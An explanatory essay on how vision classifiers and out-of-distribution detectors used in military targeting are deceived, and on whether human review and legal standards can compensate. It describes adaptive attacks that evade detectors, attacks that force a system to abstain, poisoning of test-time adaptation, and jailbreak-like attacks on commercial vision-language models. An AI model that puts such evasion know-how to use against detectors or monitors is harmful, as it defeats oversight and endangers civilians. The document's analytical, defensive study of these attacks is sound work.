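Suppose a detector flags 99 of the 100 decoy designs that engineers have collected. An enemy who picks one of these designs at random has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, but an enemy who can test all 100 will build only the one that passes, and the detector will miss every decoy. The 1% miss rate is accurate as an average over the designs, but it doesn't apply when the enemy can choose the design that works.

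*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. It also suggests scoring a defence by the attack that works best on each image. If three attacks each succeed on a different 30% of images, the defence fails on 90% of images, although reporting each attack separately would give a failure rate of 30%.

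Developers find it hard to test their own defences against attackers who know about them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 recently published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

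Breaking a defence normally takes an expert's time, but in March 2025 Carlini and colleagues found that the best AI agent they tested could break 21% of real research defences without help. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

### The limit on telling decoys from targets

Let P be the distribution of sensor readings from real targets and Q the distribution from decoys. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of readings:

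TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of readings A

A detector accepts some set of readings, A. If it accepts 95% of real targets and the distance is 0.1, then:

share of decoys accepted = Q(A) ≥ P(A) − TV(P, Q) = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

It therefore accepts at least 85% of the decoys, and it may accept more. Suppose a radar records only whether an echo is strong, medium or weak:

| Echo | Real targets | Decoys |
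|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Weak | 20% | 30% |

The distance here is 0.1. A detector that must accept 95% of real targets can at best reject a quarter of the weak echoes. This removes 5% of the real targets and 7.5% of the decoys, so 92.5% of the decoys get through.

The deceiver can also choose which decoy to build. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves a general result for this situation while studying how to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones:

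best gap any detector can guarantee = the smallest TV(P, Q) over all Q that the deceiver can produce

The gap is the share of real targets accepted minus the share of decoys accepted. If an enemy can build decoys at distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the guarantee depends on the smallest distance, 0.1. The result applies to every detector that uses only those readings, whatever its size or training. Even when the distance is large, a particular detector may be unsafe because it uses the readings badly.

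Yao confirmed the formula on tiny artificial images but did not estimate the distance for realistic ones. Estimating it for an inflatable tank would require many readings of real tanks and of the newest decoys, and the enemy has good reason to hide those decoys.

Better software can't increase the distance, because it only processes the same readings. The defender needs new information. If two sensors give independent readings with distances t₁ and t₂, then:

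combined distance ≤ 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

If the distance is 0.1 for radar and 0.8 for a heat camera, the combined distance is at most 0.82. The minimum share of decoys accepted falls from 85% with radar alone to 13% with both sensors.

New information can come from another sensor, from context or from watching for longer. Each of these makes deception more expensive:

| New information | What the deceiver has to add | Where it helps least |
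|---|---|---|
| Another sensor | A heater, radar reflector or radio transmitter for each decoy | Against decoys that already imitate several signals |
| Context, such as tracks and supply trucks | Fake tracks, extra vehicles and a plausible location | Where real and fake equipment stand together |
| Time | Crews and fuel to move the decoys and keep up the imitation | Against incoming missiles, which leave only seconds |

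These costs are inferred from what each imitation would require, not measured. Russia has apparently accepted the first cost, since its newest inflatable decoys imitate heat and radio emissions. Observing a decoy over time helps only if it eventually behaves differently from the real thing.

### OOD detectors that an attacker has studied

Real detectors can fail long before they reach this limit. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals, because an attack that preserves one might disturb another: the classifier's raw scores, how close its answer is to changing, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested.

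They then tested an attacker with full access to TriScore who could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The table shows how many pictures the classifier got wrong and TriScore failed to flag, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar pictures.

| Network | Attack that ignored TriScore | Attack designed against TriScore |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
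| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looked safest in the first test and did worst in the second, so a developer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the network that was easiest to defeat. The same altered pictures also got past several standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although Gursoy and Mansard had not designed them for those detectors.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied pictures changed so heavily that people would struggle to recognise them, while the classifier kept the original label with almost 100% confidence. Detectors based on confidence or energy flagged none of them. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them until the attacker took it into account, and then it failed too. But the pictures rarely fooled other networks. On ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the original label only about 10%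 of the time, so an attacker would probably need a copy of the system.

An enemy might get one from a drone that crashes behind its lines. All of these experiments altered image files, so they don't measure how often a painted or printed object would get past the same detectors.

### Confident errors under attack

Confidence thresholds also become less useful under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested networks trained to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures. When 5% of the answers were allowed to be wrong, three leading methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the attacked pictures.

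The network with 26% coverage classified about 52% of the attacked pictures correctly. If it had been more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, it could have answered 0.52 ÷ 0.95 = 55% of the pictures with 95% accuracy. It lost about half of that coverage because it was more confident in some wrong answers than in some right ones. The attack was designed only to cause wrong labels, so an attacker who also aimed for high confidence in them might do more damage.

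Sournac and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a network resists wrong labels and how well it ranks its answers. Their training method improved both, but average accuracy on clean and attacked pictures rose only from 70.3% to 71.8%.

Abstention can still help by giving the attacker less information. Yao attacked three systems that judged whether images were AI-generated. When the systems revealed all their scores, every attack succeeded. When they answered only yes, no or an abstention, the success rate fell to 0% on two systems and 9% on the third. Yao also tested plain yes-or-no answers on two of the systems, and these gave no protection. Yao cautions that a stronger attack might still work against abstention.

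A second theorem in the same paper shows how quickly secrecy can wear out. Suppose a system has random secret settings, and any one decoy design would pass under a share ρ of the possible settings. If the attacker makes q trials and sees one of M possible responses each time, then:

chance of finding a design that passes ≤ M^q × ρ

If ρ is one in a million and the enemy sees only whether the weapon fires, so that M = 2, the limit is about one in 1,000 after 10 trials. After 20 trials it exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The enemy won't necessarily succeed by then, but a weapon that fires in view of the enemy can't rely on secrecy for long.

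### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker may succeed without causing any wrong predictions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack", which makes every prediction look unreliable so that operators or other software disregard the system.

Lowering confidence seems to be easier than raising it. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) found that lowering a classifier's confidence by 10% took notably fewer trial inputs than raising it by the same amount. In one experiment, average confidence fell from 92% to 75%. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports a test on industrial sensor data in which an attack forced a monitoring system to abstain on 96% of queries. A sudden rise in abstentions at least alerts the operators, whereas a successful deception may go unnoticed.

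Ordinary paint might have the same effect. If dazzle stripes push a truck out of distribution, as Humphreys expects, a good OOD detector will flag the truck and the weapon will not fire, which is what the truck's crew wanted. The safeguard would be protecting a military target even though it worked as designed.

Forced abstention is most dangerous in systems such as missile defences, where holding fire can lead to deaths. Operators could lower the threshold to get the system working again, but it would then accept more inputs that an attacker designed to be misread. If the system sends doubtful cases to other experts, the attacker may also influence who receives them. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that steer cases towards a less accurate expert or towards the attacker's associate.

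### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* uses altered pictures as training examples. In simplified form, Yan and Yin give the objective as:

minimise, over the network's numbers θ, the average of the largest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) for any δ between −ε and +ε

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change it can find to each training picture, then adjusts the network to classify the changed picture correctly. The defence covers changes up to a size limit, ε, which on ImageNet is usually 4 steps out of 255 for each colour value. It isn't designed for patterned clothing, new camouflage or new types of vehicle.

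This protection greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared ImageNet networks trained this way with a reference network that scored 93.6% on such pictures. The protected networks scored between 50% and 84% on unaltered pictures, and between 26% and 64% under attack. Even the best of them made about 2.5 times as many errors on unaltered pictures as the reference network. Some of the difference comes from network design, but a substantial loss remained when the study compared networks of the same design.

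*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one Swin-B network trained to resist attacks correctly classified 79.1% of ordinary pictures and 53.1% of attacked ones.

These defences have not solved the problem for commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial vision-language models with techniques known for about a decade. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or miss sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Real attackers could do better by testing several altered images privately and using the one that works.

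### Certificates for small changes

Adversarial training resists the attacks that engineers have tried. A *certificate* proves that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. In *randomised smoothing*, the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and gives the most common label. Yan and Yin give the certified radius as:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

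Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of copies that get the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.64.

A change of 0.64 is very small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, it moves each value by less than half a brightness step. If colours run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is well outside the certificate. The certificate is useful against someone who edits an image file, but it covers almost nothing an opponent could do with paint.

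Certified accuracy falls quickly as the allowed change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives results for an earlier method on CIFAR-10. The size of a change is the sum of the changes to all colour values. The method certified correct answers for 69.8% of pictures against a total change of 0.5, but only 29.2% against a total change of 3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a total change of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white.

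Smoothing is also slow. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each picture, and that it has a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of issuing a false certificate. In the earlier strike example, 0.1% was the entire error allowance.

Engineers can instead design the network to limit how much a change in its input can change its output, an approach that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews. If the top label's score leads the next by m, and an input change of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most K, then no change smaller than m ÷ K can alter the answer. This certificate requires no random sampling, but it still covers only small changes.

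### Certificates for patches and OOD detectors

Patches require a different kind of certificate, because a patch can change a few pixels completely. One method classifies narrow strips of the picture separately and counts each result as a vote. Suppose a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 51 of them (32 + 20 − 1). Changing one strip's result from tank to truck reduces the tank's lead by two votes, so the patch could reduce it by at most 102. If the tank leads by more than that, no patch of that width can reverse the result.

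Because each vote uses less than a tenth of the picture, the system loses clues that depend on seeing the whole vehicle. The guarantee also covers only patches up to the stated width. A camouflage pattern over a whole truck could appear in every strip that shows the truck.

An OOD detector can have a certificate too. If its score changes by at most K per unit of change to the picture, and an unfamiliar picture scores m below the threshold, then no change smaller than m ÷ K will get that picture accepted. The same calculation gives a minimum size for any change that could make the system abstain on a familiar picture. But the certificate doesn't help with an unfamiliar object that the detector accepts unaltered, which often happens when the object resembles a known class.

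Certification probably makes those near cases harder, because a detector whose score can change only slowly can't give very different scores to two similar pictures, even when one shows a tank and the other a good decoy. A certified detector would therefore be most useful for objects far from the training classes, where, without an attack, ordinary detectors already work best.

### Combining sensors

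*Sensor fusion* combines evidence from several sensors, such as a camera and a heat sensor. It can help against physical deception because paint that confuses the camera may do nothing to the heat signature. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a deceiver can fool each sensor half the time, independently, whether by hiding a real target or by creating a false one:

| Rule | False target accepted | Real target hidden |
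|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report a target | 25% | 75% |
| Either sensor is enough | 75% | 25% |

Requiring two sensors to agree on a target protects bystanders but makes evasion easier, because the enemy has to defeat only one sensor. The system also misses more real targets when nobody is attacking it. If each sensor independently recognises 95% of real targets, both recognise only about 90%.

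The percentages are invented, and real sensors are rarely independent. A decoy that imitates both heat and shape could fool both sensors at once, which would remove most of the protection shown in the first row.

### Updating the model on incoming data

In *test-time adaptation*, which Huang and colleagues tested on CLIP, a model adjusts itself to unlabelled images as they arrive. Many methods adjust the network to make its answers on the latest batch of images more confident. The system has no correct labels to check against, so an opponent who supplies some of the images can influence how it classifies the others.

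Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, tested an attack on this process. The attacker tried to make the adapted model give a chosen label to any image with a particular mark, such as a small patch, while treating other images normally. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time overall. On corrupted ImageNet images, its success rate ranged from 88% to 97% across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark. Without the attack, almost none of the marked images received the chosen label.

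An operator would have had trouble noticing. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal, whereas an older attack produced a conspicuous excess of one label. Existing defences mostly failed:

- Discarding uncertain images did not help, because the attacker's images looked more certain than ordinary ones.
- A method that used medians to limit the influence of extreme values still let the attack succeed about 80% of the time.
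- Averaging the model's updates over time cut success to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it again to about 41%.

The attacker needed a copy of the original model, and the system had to process the attacker's images in the same batch as the marked ones. The experiments also used precise changes to image files. The crew of an enemy truck can affect what a drone's camera sees, but they can't control each pixel. The danger is clearer for a shared service that accepts image files from many sources.

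OOD detectors that update themselves have a similar weakness. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector that stores new examples as it works. Without a strict check on what it stored, more than 90% of the stored examples were wrong. A strict check kept that share below 1%, but the detector still missed unfamiliar inputs that resembled familiar ones. As the resemblance increased, the share of unfamiliar inputs it detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, so an operator monitoring only false alarms would not have noticed the failure.

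Developers can close this route by freezing the model while it is in use and retraining it only on images that people have labelled and checked. But checking takes time, and in the earlier repainting example, a 21-day update cycle was already too slow for trucks whose pattern changed every 14 days.

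## Does sending uncertain cases to a person solve the problem?

When a system withholds its answer, the usual plan is to send the case to a person. A version of this works well in breast-cancer screening. It is much less reliable in combat, where the reviewer may have only seconds, no other source of information, and a picture that an enemy designed to mislead. Mistakes that the system makes with high confidence may not reach the reviewer at all.

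### Confident errors are never deferred

The selective classifier described earlier classified 700 of 1,000 pictures and got 14 of them wrong. It gave no answer for the other 300, including 86 that it would have misclassified. Suppose a reviewer labels those 300 and is right 84% of the time, like the human analysts in the Maven test. The reviewer makes 48 mistakes, so the total is 62, compared with 100 if the classifier had labeled every picture itself.

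total errors = confident errors + reviewer's errors on deferred cases

The 84% is probably too high, because people also find blurred and ambiguous pictures hard. But even a perfect reviewer would not see the 14 confident errors, or any of the 140 if a distribution shift raised their number that far. The experimental Air Force program that Simpson described was usually wrong but reported about 90% confidence. If its scores on individual images were close to 90%, a rule that sent everything below 80% to a person would have sent almost nothing.

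Human review also misses hidden targets. When a patterned uniform keeps a detector from registering a soldier, the detector produces no bounding box or score, so there is no case to send to a person.

An army could instead have a person approve every strike, as Ukrainian drone makers say they do. The reviewer then sees the machine's confident false targets, but has many more cases to check, each with the machine's answer attached. The benefit depends on how often the reviewer accepts a wrong answer:

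chance of a wrong strike = chance the machine is wrong × chance the reviewer accepts the wrong answer

If 10% of the machine's proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer accepts one in ten of those, wrong strikes fall to 1% of proposals. If the reviewer accepts eight in ten, they fall only to 8%.

### What a reviewer needs to overrule a machine

A reviewer needs four things to correct a machine, and combat can remove each of them:

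| Requirement | What happens without it | How combat removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The reviewer repeats the machine's mistake | Jamming cuts the link to other sensors, or there is no time to consult them |
| Time | The reviewer approves cases without checking them | Missiles arrive in seconds, and targets arrive faster than people can check them |
| Competence | The reviewer can't recognise the mistake | High volume tires experts and brings in less experienced staff |
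| Authority to refuse | The reviewer sees the mistake but the strike goes ahead | Commanders treat delay as failure, or jamming stops the refusal from reaching the weapon |

Distribution shift also increases the reviewers' workload. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects an hour and defers 5% of them. Five reviewers who spend six minutes on each case can just keep up with the 50 deferrals. If fog raises the deferral rate to 30%, they receive 300 cases an hour and have one minute for each. The cases are also harder. An enemy who can force the system to abstain can create the same overload.

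The war with Iran shows how fast targeting has become. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces alone had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Planners had probably approved many of these targets before the war, so we can't tell from the pace of the strikes how long anyone spent on each one. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

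Fewer people may also be doing the checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and did nothing but check 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each target would get 24 hours. Some of the saved labour was presumably clerical, but some of those 2,000 people could also have noticed a mistake.

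### When no person can be reached

Designers have to decide in advance what a system will do if its link to the reviewer fails. For a weapon searching for trucks, the safest default is to hold fire, then return or disarm itself when its time runs out. It should never treat a missing reply as approval or as a reason to lower its confidence threshold. An enemy could protect its trucks by jamming the link, but the side using the weapon would usually lose only an opportunity to strike. If the weapon fired when jammed, the enemy could prevent human review wherever it had set up decoys.

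A missile defence system can't always hold fire, but its operators can decide beforehand which objects it may engage on its own, preferably using measurements such as speed and course that don't depend on recognising an image. They can also limit this permission to a small area and a few hours.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, gives a similar example of a ground attack. It argues that an army might send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench without live supervision, because the trench is purely military and the mission is strictly limited in place and time. Here a person makes the judgement before launch. That judgement becomes less reliable as time passes, and it doesn't cover a medic who enters the trench or a soldier who surrenders there.

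### How often people follow a machine's wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause errors of *commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

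Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that AI advice had a very large effect on people's decisions in simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, 135 participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

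When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They also changed their decision about whether to fire in 61.9% of these cases. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed their answers in most cases.

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not meant to model real military targeting. Participants also could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol had disappeared. Those who reversed their answer started with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who kept it. Deferring to a seemingly competent partner is understandable when your own memory is poor. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a reviewer lacks independent information, but weaker evidence about an analyst who can zoom in or request another image.

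Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young adults who had attended university. The young adults came from a nine-country survey of 9,000 people, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

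Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the young adults did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the young adults, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but skill at the task could also explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the young adults 52%, when guessing would give about 50%. The adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice trials are a rough measure of ability. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and the cadets were students, not officers in combat.

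The cadets followed advice more often when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. Across human and AI advisers, they switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Trusting a well-tested source is sensible when conditions match the tests, but after a distribution shift it could lead a trained officer to rely on a system that has stopped working.

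Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, which matter when camouflage prevents an alert.

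Better machines may make their reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Working with a machine can also change a person's own judgement. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its classification errors after the researchers took it away.

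People's own reports of their trust can look more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted an AI adviser's moral judgement, and none described following it blindly. But these were written explanations of moral choices, and people may not notice how much a machine's label affects what they think they see.

Deferral probably reduces automation bias, because a reviewer who knows that the machine's confidence is low has less reason to copy its answer. The bias is more dangerous when people approve the machine's confident answers, which deferral does not flag as uncertain.

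### People looking at the same deceptive image

How well a person can correct a deceived classifier depends on the kind of deception. People can probably see through striped paint and most adversarial patterns. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, for example, only 21% of respondents thought a deceptive image contained a real sign.

Decoys are different because many are built to fool people too. A reviewer who sees only a video of a good inflatable tank may agree with the software. A picture of a closed van also doesn't show its cargo. A second look at the same image adds little in these cases, so the reviewer needs a heat reading, a report from the ground or time to watch what the vehicle does.

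The 21% also comes from people who judged the picture without seeing a machine's confident answer. Neither Holbrook and colleagues nor Kahn and colleagues used images designed to deceive a classifier. Their results therefore can't show how often a reviewer would reject the label "tank" on a bus with an adversarial pattern.

One precaution is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Both experiments did this, and many participants still changed their minds. A stricter rule would forbid firing whenever the reviewer's first answer differs from the machine's, until new information settles the question. This would prevent reviewers from abandoning a correct objection because the machine disagreed, though the attacker would lose some real targets.

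### Why review worked in breast-cancer screening

A Swedish trial provides strong evidence that people and image-recognition software can work well together. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

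| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant. The 12% reduction in cancers between screenings could have been due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than its preset margin.

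At least one radiologist read every scan, so a confident low-risk score removed only the second reader. This avoids the main weakness of reviewing only deferred cases. The data were also familiar, and no one was trying to deceive the software. The scans came from routine screening in one country, and the trial used one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

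Follow-up made the remaining errors tolerable. The trial's figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women and raised about 15 false alarms, so roughly 70% of its alarms were wrong. A woman with a suspicious scan has further tests before treatment, which can correct a false alarm. A weapon that fired on every alarm would mostly hit the wrong targets if its alarms were wrong as often. Doctors also learned about many missed cancers when women later became ill, but an army often lacks such feedback.

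### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. According to KEYT, members of Congress say that an investigator submitted a first report in April and that US Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

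Officials described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026) in March. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates. Satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the building from the base. They also showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and human error was more probable.

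Later reports gave AI a larger role. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, in which three sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The targeting platform itself contained such alerts. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the unreleased review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the review also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

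Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

None of these accounts establishes that a classifier mistook an image of the school for a military building. Maven could have recommended the site because the intelligence database already listed it as a target. If so, the database label was out of date but the image was correct, so checking the image again might have prevented the strike. The Pentagon's findings could still show that image recognition played a part.

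If the reports are right, the case is better evidence about human review. Independent information was available, and people received alerts to use it, but officials in a hurry went ahead without checking. They might have done the same after an additional warning from an OOD detector. The missing safeguard was a rule blocking the strike until someone had resolved the warning.

### What a fair comparison with people would measure

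People also misidentify targets, so some argue that machines need only make fewer mistakes than people do. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The argument is right that a machine doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. If it would kill fewer civilians than human analysts do, more civilians would die without it. But a single disaster can't show whether people or machines are more accurate in general, and human analysts did better in the public figures from Maven's 2024 tests.

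*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that testers should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. Depending on its skill, care and knowledge of a system's limits, a crew may get good results from a weak system or misuse a strong one. Testers would therefore give both groups the same mission, with the same time pressure, bad weather and decoys, and let a separate team adapt the decoys to each group's methods.

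They should count attacks on civilians separately from missed targets, since a single accuracy score can hide a rise in one if the other falls. They should also count total harm. Suppose people alone carry out 200 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target, while people with AI carry out 1,000 and 2% do. The group with AI has half the error rate but makes 20 wrong strikes instead of 8. Supporters of using AI could reply that the extra strikes might shorten the war, but they would need evidence for that. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

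Testers would also have to report how errors cluster, because identical copies of a model can all make the same mistake.

Exercises can measure most of this because the testers know what every object is. In war, someone has to investigate after the strike to learn what it hit. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, and that without such checks a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

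## What proof should be required before a classifier may trigger a strike, and can tests supply it?

Reviewers miss some of a classifier's mistakes, so an army also needs evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. Existing law requires care and review but doesn't set an acceptable error rate. With enough money, testers could show that a classifier errs less than once in 10,000 cases under fixed conditions, but not under conditions that nobody sampled. Their evidence also weakens whenever engineers retrain the model or the enemy changes tactics.

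### What the law already requires

Most of the relevant law is older than learned classifiers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Those who plan an attack must take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian and calling the attack off if it turns out to be. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a building such as a school or a house is not in military use. The protocol also obliges states to review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, stresses.

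States disagree about the rule on doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The United States never joined the protocol. In its Law of War Manual, it used to deny that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained any such rule. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Turkey, another non-member, told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that accepting draft wording on autonomous weapons did not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

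The scope of this rule affects a classifier's confidence threshold. Under Chow's rule, an army whose weapon fires at 90% confidence treats a wrong strike as only ten times as harmful as holding fire. At the 99.9% threshold in the earlier example, it treats a wrong strike as a thousand times as harmful. Lawyers can argue about which threshold fits the word "doubt", but the treaty contains no figure to settle the question.

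US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a system works as expected against adaptive opponents who use practicable countermeasures. The system must finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or consult its operator. Testers must examine it again after any changes, including those from machine learning. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure, but the directive sets no numerical limit for either.

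A universal maximum error rate would be hard to set, because the same classifier has a different error rate in every setting. Governments are probably also reluctant to state how many mistaken strikes they would accept. But without a set maximum, two armies can test the same weapon, get the same results and disagree about whether it is reliable enough.

### Two more years of drafting in Geneva

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. LAWS can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on these systems.

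The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) calls on states to test these systems, including with realistic simulations of operational use, but it doesn't specify an error rate. It also calls on them to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Another clause would stop a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning while in use.

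It also left out reliability, as participants pointed out at a January consultation described in Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Reliability was back by July, when the draft required target identification, selection and engagement to be "adequately predictable and reliable" and called for tests in realistic and variable environments, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In September, the group's chair told delegates that some of them did not regard terms in this part of the text as agreed legal concepts, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair added an explanation of the terms to persuade them.

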